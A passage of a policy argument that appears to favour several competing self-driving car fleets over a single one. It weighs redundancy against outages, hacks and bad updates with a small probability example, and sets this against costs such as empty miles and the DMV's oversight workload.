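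Having several systems would also make roads safer in a way that a single well-regulated fleet can't. Engineers whose managers reject an idea can take it to a rival. One company's software may handle a situation that another's can't, and developers might eventually combine two independent systems so that one still works when the other fails. If hackers or a bad update grounded one fleet, another could keep carrying passengers. If each of two fleets had a 5% chance of a shutdown in a given year, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of both having one that year would be one in 400, and the chance of both being down at once would be even lower. A power cut or an earthquake could still stop both, so emergency planning would still be necessary.

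Competition would mean smaller networks, which tend to drive more empty miles between passengers and make it harder to match strangers who could share a ride. The DMV would also have more safety cases to read. But it already oversees dozens of testing companies, and premise 4 only requires that one company answer for each car. A city with three such companies could still order any of them to stop, and doing so would be much easier.
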